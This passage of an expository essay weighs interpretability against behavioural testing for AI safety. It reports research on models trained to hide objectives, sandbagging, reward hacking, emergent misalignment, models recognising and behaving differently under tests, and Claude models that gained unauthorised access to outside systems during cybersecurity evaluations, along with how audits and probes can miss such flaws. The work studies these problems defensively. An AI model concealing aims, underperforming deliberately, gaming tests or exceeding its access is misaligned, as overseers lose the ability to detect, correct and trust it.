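For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the method finds "spider" in the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for "ant" and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, similar swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

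Another of their experiments shows most clearly why correlation isn't enough. They gave the model a Spanish passage that never named its language, and set it various tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the list of words at similar rates whatever the task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When the task was to name a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. A probe could have read the language in every case, but the representation it read affected only some of the answers.

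This part of the activity never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a layer, but it has a large influence on what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of a concept into the part that fell within this activity and the rest. Swapping the first part for that of another concept moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this distinction to the one between a person's conscious thoughts and the brain's control of posture. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

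Anthropic has also used the method to audit models for hidden intentions. The Spanish experiment suggests some caution, because a model can do a task without using the words in the list. A model could therefore behave badly out of something more like habit, even if nothing alarming appears there. The method also handles only concepts that fit a single vocabulary entry, unless researchers extend it, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

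### What lies outside the network

Each of these methods starts from the activity *h*. For a given model, *h* depends only on what the model has received and written so far. If the model has the same text in two situations, *h* is the same in both, so no probe, feature or circuit can distinguish them.

In the prescription example, for instance, the model drafted the dangerous renewal before the hospital stopped the tablets, so its internal activity was exactly what it would have been if the hospital had left the treatment alone. Even a complete and correct account of the network would not mention the overnight update or the nurse's outdated list. Some critics doubt that anyone could produce such an account of a large model, but this limit would remain even if someone did.

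Tools and other models are also outside the network. A model's internal activity may show that it is about to request a payment, but not whether the payment program will check the amount. If someone divides a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and gives them to different models, each model receives only its own piece. The activity can reflect these surroundings only when information about them reaches the model as input. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5's activity marked some suspicious search results as an attempt to plant instructions.

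Smith and colleagues expect ordinary probes to need little computation to monitor models in use. A probe used this way would be a component of the AI system, and its value would depend on facts outside the network. Suppose it catches 99% of harmful messages, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one message in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 messages, it flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. Only about one in 11 of these 1,098 alerts is correct, and someone needs the time and authority to deal with all of them.

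## What has looking inside a model revealed that testing its behaviour missed?

Examining a model's internal activity might reveal flaws that tests don't bring out. For example, the model might behave well only because something in its input marks the situation as a test, or it might have learned an aim that affects its behaviour only in circumstances no tester thinks to create. Internal activity can't reveal problems outside the model, such as a nurse working from an outdated list.

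Suppose the prescription model misbehaves only when a message contains a detail that turns up once in 100,000 requests. A tester who tries 10,000 ordinary requests has about a 90% chance of never seeing the problem (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90). Testing the whole practice wouldn't help, because the nurse and the pharmacy system would receive the same good drafts. If the model behaves differently under test, testing it with the nurse will be just as misleading as testing it alone.

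Evaluators could also make their tests more realistic, so that the text gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. The practice could replay old requests, for example. This is harder for dangerous situations that haven't happened yet, because someone has to invent them.

### Auditing games

In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what the objective was. It involved reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Three of the teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training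 data.

The game shows that investigators can use features to find an aim they didn't know about. It is weaker evidence that they needed the features, since a team with access to the training data might find the same documents with an ordinary text search. Four teams are also too few to measure how much each method contributed.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which a single auditing team examined ten models to find which were sandbagging. A sandbagging model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, which might hide a dangerous skill. The researchers report that access to the models' behaviour alone was not enough to identify the sandbaggers. Sparse autoencoders and probes later looked promising, but by then the researchers knew which models to suspect, and they caution that this is not strong evidence that the same methods would have won the game.

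### Persona features

In both games, somebody had deliberately planted the flaw the auditors were looking for. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, studied misbehaviour that spread well beyond what the training data demonstrated. Other researchers had already found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further on a small, specialised set of examples) to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced it with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on the bad car advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

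To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average strength on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, then selected 1,000 that had become stronger. They steered the model along each of these and kept the ten with the most effect on malicious answers. The most effective one responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models give fewer.

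Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. Some of these characters typically give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens them, along with their other bad habits. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that this is only part of the explanation. When prompted to adopt different personas, models trained on insecure code showed less varied internal activity than the original models did, so the training may also have damaged their ability to keep characters distinct.

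Wang and colleagues also checked whether the internal signal appeared before the misbehaviour. They fine-tuned separate models on 6,000 examples each, varying the proportion of bad examples. The toxic persona feature was already substantially stronger at 5% bad examples, although these models still scored 0% for malicious answers. Mild misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

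The signal therefore appeared first in the sense that it took a smaller amount of bad data to produce the signal than to change the behaviour. The experiment did not follow a single model over time to see whether the feature rose before the behaviour changed. It is also unclear whether the signal at 5% was an early warning or a false alarm, because those models may have been harmless in practice.

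Another experiment makes it more plausible that a model's internal features can be used to detect problems that a behavioural test misses. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating in programming tasks. It still scored 0% on the 44 questions, but the toxic persona feature was stronger than in a comparison model that hadn't learned to cheat. Further tests showed that the cheating model was more likely to give confident answers that depended on tools it didn't have, to remove safety checks, and to invent facts.

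But behavioural tests also found this problem once researchers asked about the right things. The feature gave little indication of what to ask about, and strengthening it in the original model did not increase false answers about tools. In a related experiment, reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in that working, so reading it would have provided a clue without any need to examine features.

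Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch because they had already studied models that misbehaved. They repeated the first step without the test questions, comparing activity only on the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcastic characters were still among the 100 that increased most. An auditor who read all 100 might have become suspicious, but would still have needed to test the model's behaviour to find out which ones did harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case because the misbehaviour was frequent, a program could recognise it, and there was only a short period of training to examine.

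### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model sometimes writes that a situation looks like a test, but in other cases that information is present only in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the two in the openly released Olmo 3 models and found that the internal signal doesn't necessarily predict whether a model will mention a test. Evaluators who count only these mentions may underestimate how easily a model can tell tests from real use.

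Detectors for unspoken evaluation awareness are hard to check, because nobody knows when a model has recognised an evaluation without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trains a model to write a section sign (§) when it recognises an evaluation, and never to say so in words. Researchers can then check a detector's results against the sign. They still have to show that the detector works on models without this training.

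Anthropic has published some of its own measurements in system cards, the test reports it releases with new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* had sections on evaluation awareness and on filtering test scenarios for realism. In the later card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations seemed largely to distinguish evaluations from real use, and that evaluation awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

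To measure these effects, Anthropic steers the model by suppressing the directions linked to being tested, then repeats its behavioural tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the result for that model, which became modestly more willing to follow harmful standing instructions and help with misuse, while other kinds of behaviour changed little.

Anthropic offered two interpretations. Opus 4.6 might be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the ordinary tests suggested. Or suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, it would also be suspicious of a real criminal, which would mean that the ordinary tests were accurate and the steering disabled a working safeguard. thezvi thought it should not be very hard to find out which interpretation was right.

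The results for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, were similar. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppressing the directions made the model more cooperative with misuse but had little effect on deception or attempts to gain power. Even then, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without any steering. Anthropic reported that the effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, but still modest.

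Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of a single model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

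Anthropic also looked inside Mythos 5.2 for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through the transcript of each automated test, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made.

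| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. That is a fair criticism. A model that refuses a harmful request because it suspects a test, and one that merely answers more formally for that reason, could both score 6. Only the first would make the safety results look too good. Anthropic had already tested earlier models for such an effect by steering them, so readers could reasonably expect the same for this one.

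### Effects on releases

None of these internal findings clearly changed a release. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 after finding that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, and it released Mythos 5.2 despite the 43% result. The findings may still have affected how much the company trusted its other tests.

The models' behaviour had a clearer effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* had described how Claude models reached the internet during such tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing transcripts, without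 having to look inside the models. It still released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but restricted Mythos to approved users.

### Audits with and without access to internals

Human teams can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess.

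The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every investigation with ten guesses. It succeeded if any one of them was right. With nothing but an ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three most effective tools all worked from outside the model, with a second AI generating varied prompts:

| Tool added to the chat | Success |
|---|---|
| The model continues plain text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
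| The model writes the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |

These are called black-box tools because they use only what goes into a model and what comes out. White-box tools read or change its internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools and found that their value depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. When it had learned from documents describing the behaviour, with the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger kind, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty was particularly unhelpful, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed up on these.

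Looking inside sometimes made a large difference. In one group of models, the agent detected a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. But it succeeded in 15 by writing the first words of the model's reply, which doesn't require looking inside. For another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, no tool for looking inside helped, while having the model write the user's messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

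The agent could also fail to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to such tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable auditor might get more from the same tools. Auditors also have limited time, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) reflects this in its audits of clinical models with planted biases by giving the auditor 15 turns, of which each request for a white-box tool uses up two.

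A white-box tool can look useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. To separate what such tools add from what questioning could reveal, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small Google model in *Pando* to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

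When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal method. When they gave false explanations or none, gradient-based methods improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. A gradient measures how much the model's decision would change if part of the input changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably improve the predictions. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the other methods mainly reflected which facts were in the input, whereas gradients reflected which facts the decision depended on.

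They also proved a limit on how much any internal tool can help:

greatest possible gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2)

Here *I* is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's next answer, beyond what the auditor already knows from the earlier decisions, the model's explanation and the new question. If the tool only repeats what the auditor knows, both *I* and the gain are zero. If *I* is 0.005 nats (natural units of information), the gain is at most 5 percentage points. A tool can therefore read a model's activity accurately and still not help an auditor whose questions have already revealed the same information.

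In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in existing models instead of planting flaws. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers a short program could produce. When the researchers renamed the program's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

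They then showed an AI agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a third tool that describes internal activity in words did not improve the agent's predictions, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games. Karvonen had worked on activation oracles, and his co-author Marks had objected to Google DeepMind's test of autoencoders, so this test did not come from opponents of the methods.

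The tools usually detected both the part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the first caused the second. The third tool reported the connection for only 0.6% of the changes that altered behaviour. This is a reason for caution about the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic's judge also has to connect internal evidence to a choice.

The result applies to tools that only read a model's activity. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because an auditor that could intervene might run something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also studied ordinary quirks, which a good reader may be able to explain from the conversation. A concealed aim might leave fewer clues in the text, so internal tools could be more useful for finding one.

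### What a clean audit is worth

The AuditBench figures give a rough idea of how much a company should be reassured when an audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and the auditor finds 58% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a flaw is

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confession. Audits of these models succeeded about 22% of the time on average. At that detection rate, the chance of a flaw after a clean audit would be about 8%, barely lower than before the audit.

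Nobody knows the detection rate for flaws that arise by accident in a commercial model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces, which would make planted flaws easier to find. The best black-box tool in their study worked especially well on models trained on documents, probably because having a model continue plain text resembles that kind of training. Developers can't count on their tools being so well suited to accidental flaws.

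Assuming no false alarms is also generous. The agent in AuditBench made ten guesses and needed only one to be right, and the researchers already knew the correct answer. A company auditing its own model would have to investigate all ten guesses without knowing whether any was correct.

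## Is a large model too complex to understand through its parts?

Tools for looking inside models have sometimes helped auditors and often haven't. The tools may simply be crude. It is also possible that a large neural network is the wrong kind of thing to take apart, just as nobody could forecast the weather by following single molecules of air. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott defend this second explanation in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They object to attempts to explain a model's behaviour through particular neurons and circuits, and their case rests on three premises:

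1. A large model is a complex system with a huge number of weakly connected parts, and scientists understand such systems best by starting from large-scale patterns.
2. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out rare cases, which is often where the danger lies.
3. More than a decade of research has produced almost nothing that lasted.

They conclude that the field should get fewer resources and that people planning for AI safety should assume it will fail.

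They still want researchers to look inside models. They favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop and which works with patterns of activity spread over many neurons. Both approaches cover only the network itself, so this dispute is about which parts of a model to study and is separate from the one between Leveson and people who test components.

The two approaches are hard to separate. A sparse autoencoder's features are directions that run across many neurons, like those used in representation engineering, yet Hendrycks and Hiscott count sparse autoencoders among the failures of mechanistic interpretability. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) define mechanistic work as a coordinated search for the parts that matter to a model's behaviour, whatever their size. By that definition, representation engineering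 is a kind of mechanistic interpretability.

### Levels of explanation

The first premise is partly right. Meteorologists don't track molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. But scientists also study complex systems at lower levels when their question requires it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that life scientists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and that no single level is the correct one. They reply directly to Hendrycks and Hiscott, arguing that a mechanism can exist at any level and that the charge of reductionism therefore does not apply.

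That answers the charge as a matter of definition but only partly answers the practical complaint, because researchers could accept high-level mechanisms in principle and still spend most of their time on small circuits.

By 2022, AI safety researchers were applying to neural networks an objection like Leveson's, that taking a system apart distorts it because the parts don't act independently. The usual reply is that reduction doesn't require independence. An analyst can study the parts and keep their interactions in the calculation, as in a simple model of an epidemic:

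new infections per day = 0.3 × *I* × *S*/*N*

Here *I* is the number of infected people, *S* is the number who can still catch the disease, and *N* is the population. In a town of 1,000 with 10 people infected, about three more catch it each day. Once half the town is infected, each infected person passes it on about half as often, because half the people they meet already have it. Repeating the calculation for each day shows infections speeding up and then slowing down, a pattern not visible in a single meeting between two people.

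The epidemic model is a counterexample to the claim that analysis by parts must fail whenever the parts affect one another. It doesn't show that such analysis will work on a language model, because every meeting in the epidemic model follows the same short rule, while a language model has billions of weights, each with its own value.

### Systems that nobody can predict without running them

A stronger argument against studying small parts relies on computational irreducibility. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between. A system is computationally irreducible if no such shortcut exists, so the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. Some researchers think ecosystems are like this and advanced AI acting in the world will be too. If so, even detailed knowledge of a model's circuits wouldn't let anyone predict its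 behaviour in a new setting.

A system can be irreducible in general and still contain parts whose behaviour people can predict. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. No general method can predict the fate of every starting pattern, but anyone who knows the game can predict that a "glider", a pattern of five cells, will move one square diagonally every four steps until it hits something.

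Nobody has shown that large language models are irreducible in the relevant sense. Even if they are, a safety analyst seldom needs to predict everything a model will write. She may only need to know whether it will raise a dose without permission. A probe that monitors a model doesn't have to predict what the model will do without running it, because the probe reads the model's activity while it runs.

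The argument is stronger when applied to predictions about an AI agent together with its surroundings. Researchers can run a model on any message they can think of, but they can't test it in advance with next year's users, markets and other AI agents. Irreducibility is therefore as much a problem for systems-based analysis as for interpretability. People who accept the argument tend to recommend simple limits on what an AI can do, since engineers can justify these without predicting its behaviour in detail. One example is the guard that keeps a drone inside its airspace.

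### Short explanations and rare cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott's second premise starts from the fact that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. A one-paragraph explanation would therefore be about a billion times smaller than the model. They argue that if such a summary were possible, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model instead. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to recognise pedestrians, someone would have solved that problem long ago.

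This is a good argument that no paragraph could completely explain a large model. It is a weaker argument against explaining particular behaviours, because some large pieces of a network can be described briefly. Kästner and Crook describe a curve-detecting circuit of neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers who studied it, led by Chris Olah, could explain how it works in a few sentences. Early neurons respond to simple patterns of light and dark, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves.

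Olah's team tested this explanation in several ways. To check whether the neurons detected curves in general or only a handful of curved objects, the team showed them artificial curves. The neurons responded whatever the colour and whether or not the shape was filled in. One of the researchers then used the explanation to set the weights of a new circuit by hand, and this circuit responded to images in much the same way as the original.

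Kästner and Crook reach almost the opposite conclusion from Hendrycks and Hiscott. They think ordinary methods for explaining AI are piecemeal because they typically explain one decision at a time, for example by highlighting the part of a photograph that mattered most. In their view, only mechanistic work can reveal how the whole network functions. The curve circuit is encouraging evidence for this, but it covers only a small part of one image network. Kästner and Crook also accept that mechanistic work can't precisely predict a model's effects in a particular social setting.

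The second premise's claim about rare cases is harder to dismiss. A summary that fits most inputs can fail on unusual ones, and Sharkey and colleagues have the same worry about circuits that match a model only on average. But knowing a mechanism can sometimes help with unusual inputs. For example, the image model CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Kästner and Crook write that nobody could have predicted this from ordinary reliability testing. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and suggests that other labels would cause similar ones.

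Researchers can also explain one rare case at length without summarising the entire model. But they have to know which case to examine, and someone worried about an undiscovered flaw doesn't know that.

Representation engineering, the method Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, also misses rare cases, so any objection to circuits on those grounds applies to it too. It probably misses more of them, because a single direction labelled "honesty" is a much shorter description of a model than a circuit diagram.

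### Strong and weak connections between parts

Critics say the complex-systems view is partly circular, since people often call a system complex because they find it hard to understand. Avoiding this requires a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on how hard the system is to understand. The social scientist Herbert Simon suggested a useful one, near decomposability, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). The university course notes *Chapter 8* define a system as nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are "weak but not negligible" and the links inside each subsystem are generally stronger than those between subsystems.

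Simon also wrote that the whole of a complex system is more than the sum of its parts, a phrase that Hendrycks and Hiscott use against mechanistic interpretability. Simon meant, more modestly, that the properties of the whole are difficult but not impossible to work out from the parts. In the passage that *Simon* (2010) quotes, he calls this "not a trivial matter" even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction.

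For a group of features inside a model, one could express near-decomposability as a ratio:

*r* = (influence on the group from outside) / (influence of its members on one another)

If *r* is close to zero, researchers can study the group alone and make only small errors. If *r* is 1 or more, the group's behaviour depends at least as much on the rest of the network as on its own members.

Hendrycks and Hiscott emphasise that complex systems have countless weak connections, but these can still add up. Suppose the members of a group influence one another with a total strength of 1, and every other group influences them with a strength of 0.01. If there are ten other groups, *r* is at most 0.1. If there are 1,000 and they all push in the same direction, *r* is 10. If each pushes in a random direction instead, they mostly cancel and *r* is typically about 0.3 (0.01 × √1,000). A researcher who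 measured the connections one at a time would find a strength of 0.01 in all three cases.

An average can also hide a connection that matters only occasionally. *Simon on complexity* (2013) notes that Simon's original essay didn't deal with non-linear causes, whose effects are out of proportion to their size, and that these make it harder to separate one subsystem's influence from another's. If a group of features receives an outside influence of 3 in one message out of 100,000 and none in the others, the average is 0.00003. The group would look almost independent, even though the outside influence would determine what happened in that one message, which might be the dangerous one.

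To settle the dispute, researchers would have to divide a large model's components into groups, change the activity in one group, and measure how much of the effect stays inside it. They would also need to compare the result with random groups of the same size, test unusual inputs, and repeat the work on models of increasing size. If little of the effect spreads outside the group under the best grouping, even on unusual inputs, circuits are a sensible way to study large models. If much of it spreads under every grouping, or the spread grows with model size, Hendrycks and Hiscott are right. Kästner and Crook likewise treat decomposability as a matter of degree that only experiments can determine.

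The indirect evidence is mixed. When researchers swapped one concept for another inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, such as "spider" for "ant", the answer usually changed as it would if each concept had a limited and fairly separate role, but the swap also often failed. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They infer that the organisation of the parts matters more than the parts themselves. It could also mean that the remaining layers don't depend much on the removed ones, which would make the model easier to understand through its parts.

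### A microprocessor studied like a brain

The neuroscientific methods that inspired some interpretability research can mislead even about a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied such methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer, which has 3,510 transistors. They treated starting up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

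"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip that ran three video games, as neuroscientists study brain damage to learn what a region does. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Each of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games. These transistors carried out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which one game needed during start-up and another didn't. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might have wrongly concluded that those that stopped only Donkey Kong were "Donkey Kong transistors".

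Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the last dot on the screen, but none of the five they displayed directly helped set that brightness. An interpretability researcher can similarly draw the wrong conclusion about what a neuron or feature does because it responds strongly to some concept.

Another of their results bears on near-decomposability. Most pairs of transistors showed little or no correlation, yet a model that assumed the transistors acted independently failed badly at predicting the activity of 64 of them together. Checking transistors in pairs did not reveal how coordinated the larger group was.

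The large-scale methods did little better, so the study does not clearly support Hendrycks and Hiscott. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they found brain-like rhythms that were side effects of the computation. They then reduced the activity of all the transistors to six overall patterns. Some of these matched real signals, including the chip's clock and the switch between reading and writing memory, but they gave little idea of how the chip processes information.

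Engineers understand this chip through its parts. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of the unit that does arithmetic. None of the methods in the study revealed this hierarchy, so the failure of particular interpretability methods is weak evidence that a network has no understandable parts.

The comparison has limits. People designed the chip in neat modules, whereas training produces whatever arrangement reduces errors. Jonas and Kording think they might have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and AI researchers can often design inputs that isolate one task. Jonas and Kording also mention a demanding standard, under which understanding part of a system means describing it accurately enough to replace it with an artificial substitute. The handmade curve circuit nearly met this standard. They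 recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are already known, as Korznikov and colleagues later did with sparse autoencoders.

### Results before and after May 2025

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their third premise with several failures. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision, looked convincing until a 2020 study found that some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence but responded to quite different sentences in another dataset. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months tracing a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found that its explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. The most recent example was Google DeepMind's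 decision in March 2025 to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

The list is selective, since it leaves out the curve circuit and the auditing game in which some teams had used features to find a hidden objective. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had cited that game a month earlier when he made the opposite case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that testing behaviour is an unreliable way to detect deception, because a deceptive model may give reassuring answers. He hoped that interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a scan that could reveal a wide range of problems, and bet strongly that this would happen within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

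Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei himself thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate, the company had found at most about 3% of them. It had traced only a few circuits and expected there to be millions. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that an MRI scan shows which regions of the brain are active without tracing thoughts through single neurons, so they think Amodei's comparison to an MRI suits their approach better than his.

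Both sides had interests in the outcome. Hendrycks recommended a method he had worked on, while Amodei wrote that Anthropic hoped to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage.

Results since May 2025 don't support the claim that returns are "roughly nonexistent". OpenAI's work on the toxic persona feature helped explain emergent misalignment, and Anthropic's steering tests for evaluation awareness are now part of the evidence it publishes when it releases a model.

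The practical gains for auditors have been much smaller. In AuditBench, tools that examined a model's internals helped little on average, and Karvonen and colleagues' results were no more encouraging. On this evidence, Anthropic's 2027 goal still looks far off.

The newer results don't clearly favour Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative either. Their advice fits the OpenAI and Anthropic findings, which relied on directions spread over many neurons. But OpenAI found its direction with a sparse autoencoder, one of the methods Hendrycks and Hiscott reject. And steering models towards honesty, a form of representation engineering, was particularly unhelpful in AuditBench.

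The advice to plan as though mechanistic interpretability will fail is sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model now, because a company shouldn't rely on a scan that misses many known flaws. This holds whether or not models are too complex to understand through their parts. Whether to fund less interpretability research is a separate decision, because it depends on what better tools might find. The microprocessor study is a reason to be cautious about predicting that from the failures of existing tools.

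## What failures appear only when models, tools and people interact?

Studying a network, however it is divided, covers only one participant in a larger process. To find out what the others contribute, experimenters compare a model's results alone with the results when people, tools or other models are involved. A gap doesn't prove that interaction caused it, because the model may have an ordinary fault that happened to show up in a group. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in systems with several AI agents, warns against assuming that interaction is the cause. Its list of open problems, drawn from an audit of 44 evaluation works, includes comparisons designed to isolate the effect of interaction.

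Developers can check whether a failure arises only from interaction by asking whether a test of the model alone could have revealed it. Such a test can include invented messages from users or other agents, since the tester is still only sending text to one model and reading its reply. If such a test could have revealed the failure, the developer needs a better component test, but if the failure depends on how real people or other agents respond, the developer has to study them too.

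### Medical advice for the public

In a 2025 trial led from Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems, drawn from ten scenarios, and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

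| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group.

Both columns cover the same models and scenarios, but the models' task differed. A model tested alone received the whole scenario, whereas participants described it to the model in their own words and often left things out. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about 70% of conversations, so much of the loss came later, when people had to pick the right suggestion out of several.

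All three models in the trial are now old, and a better model might ask about missing symptoms and make fewer, clearer suggestions. A tester could check for both behaviors without any patients, but she would first need to know, not guess, what patients leave out and which advice they ignore. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, and its results did not predict those of real people. The failure was therefore an interaction failure when they found it, but developers can now turn transcripts of such conversations into tests for later models.

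### People who make the final decision

Researchers had found similar gaps before chatbots were common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of score, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

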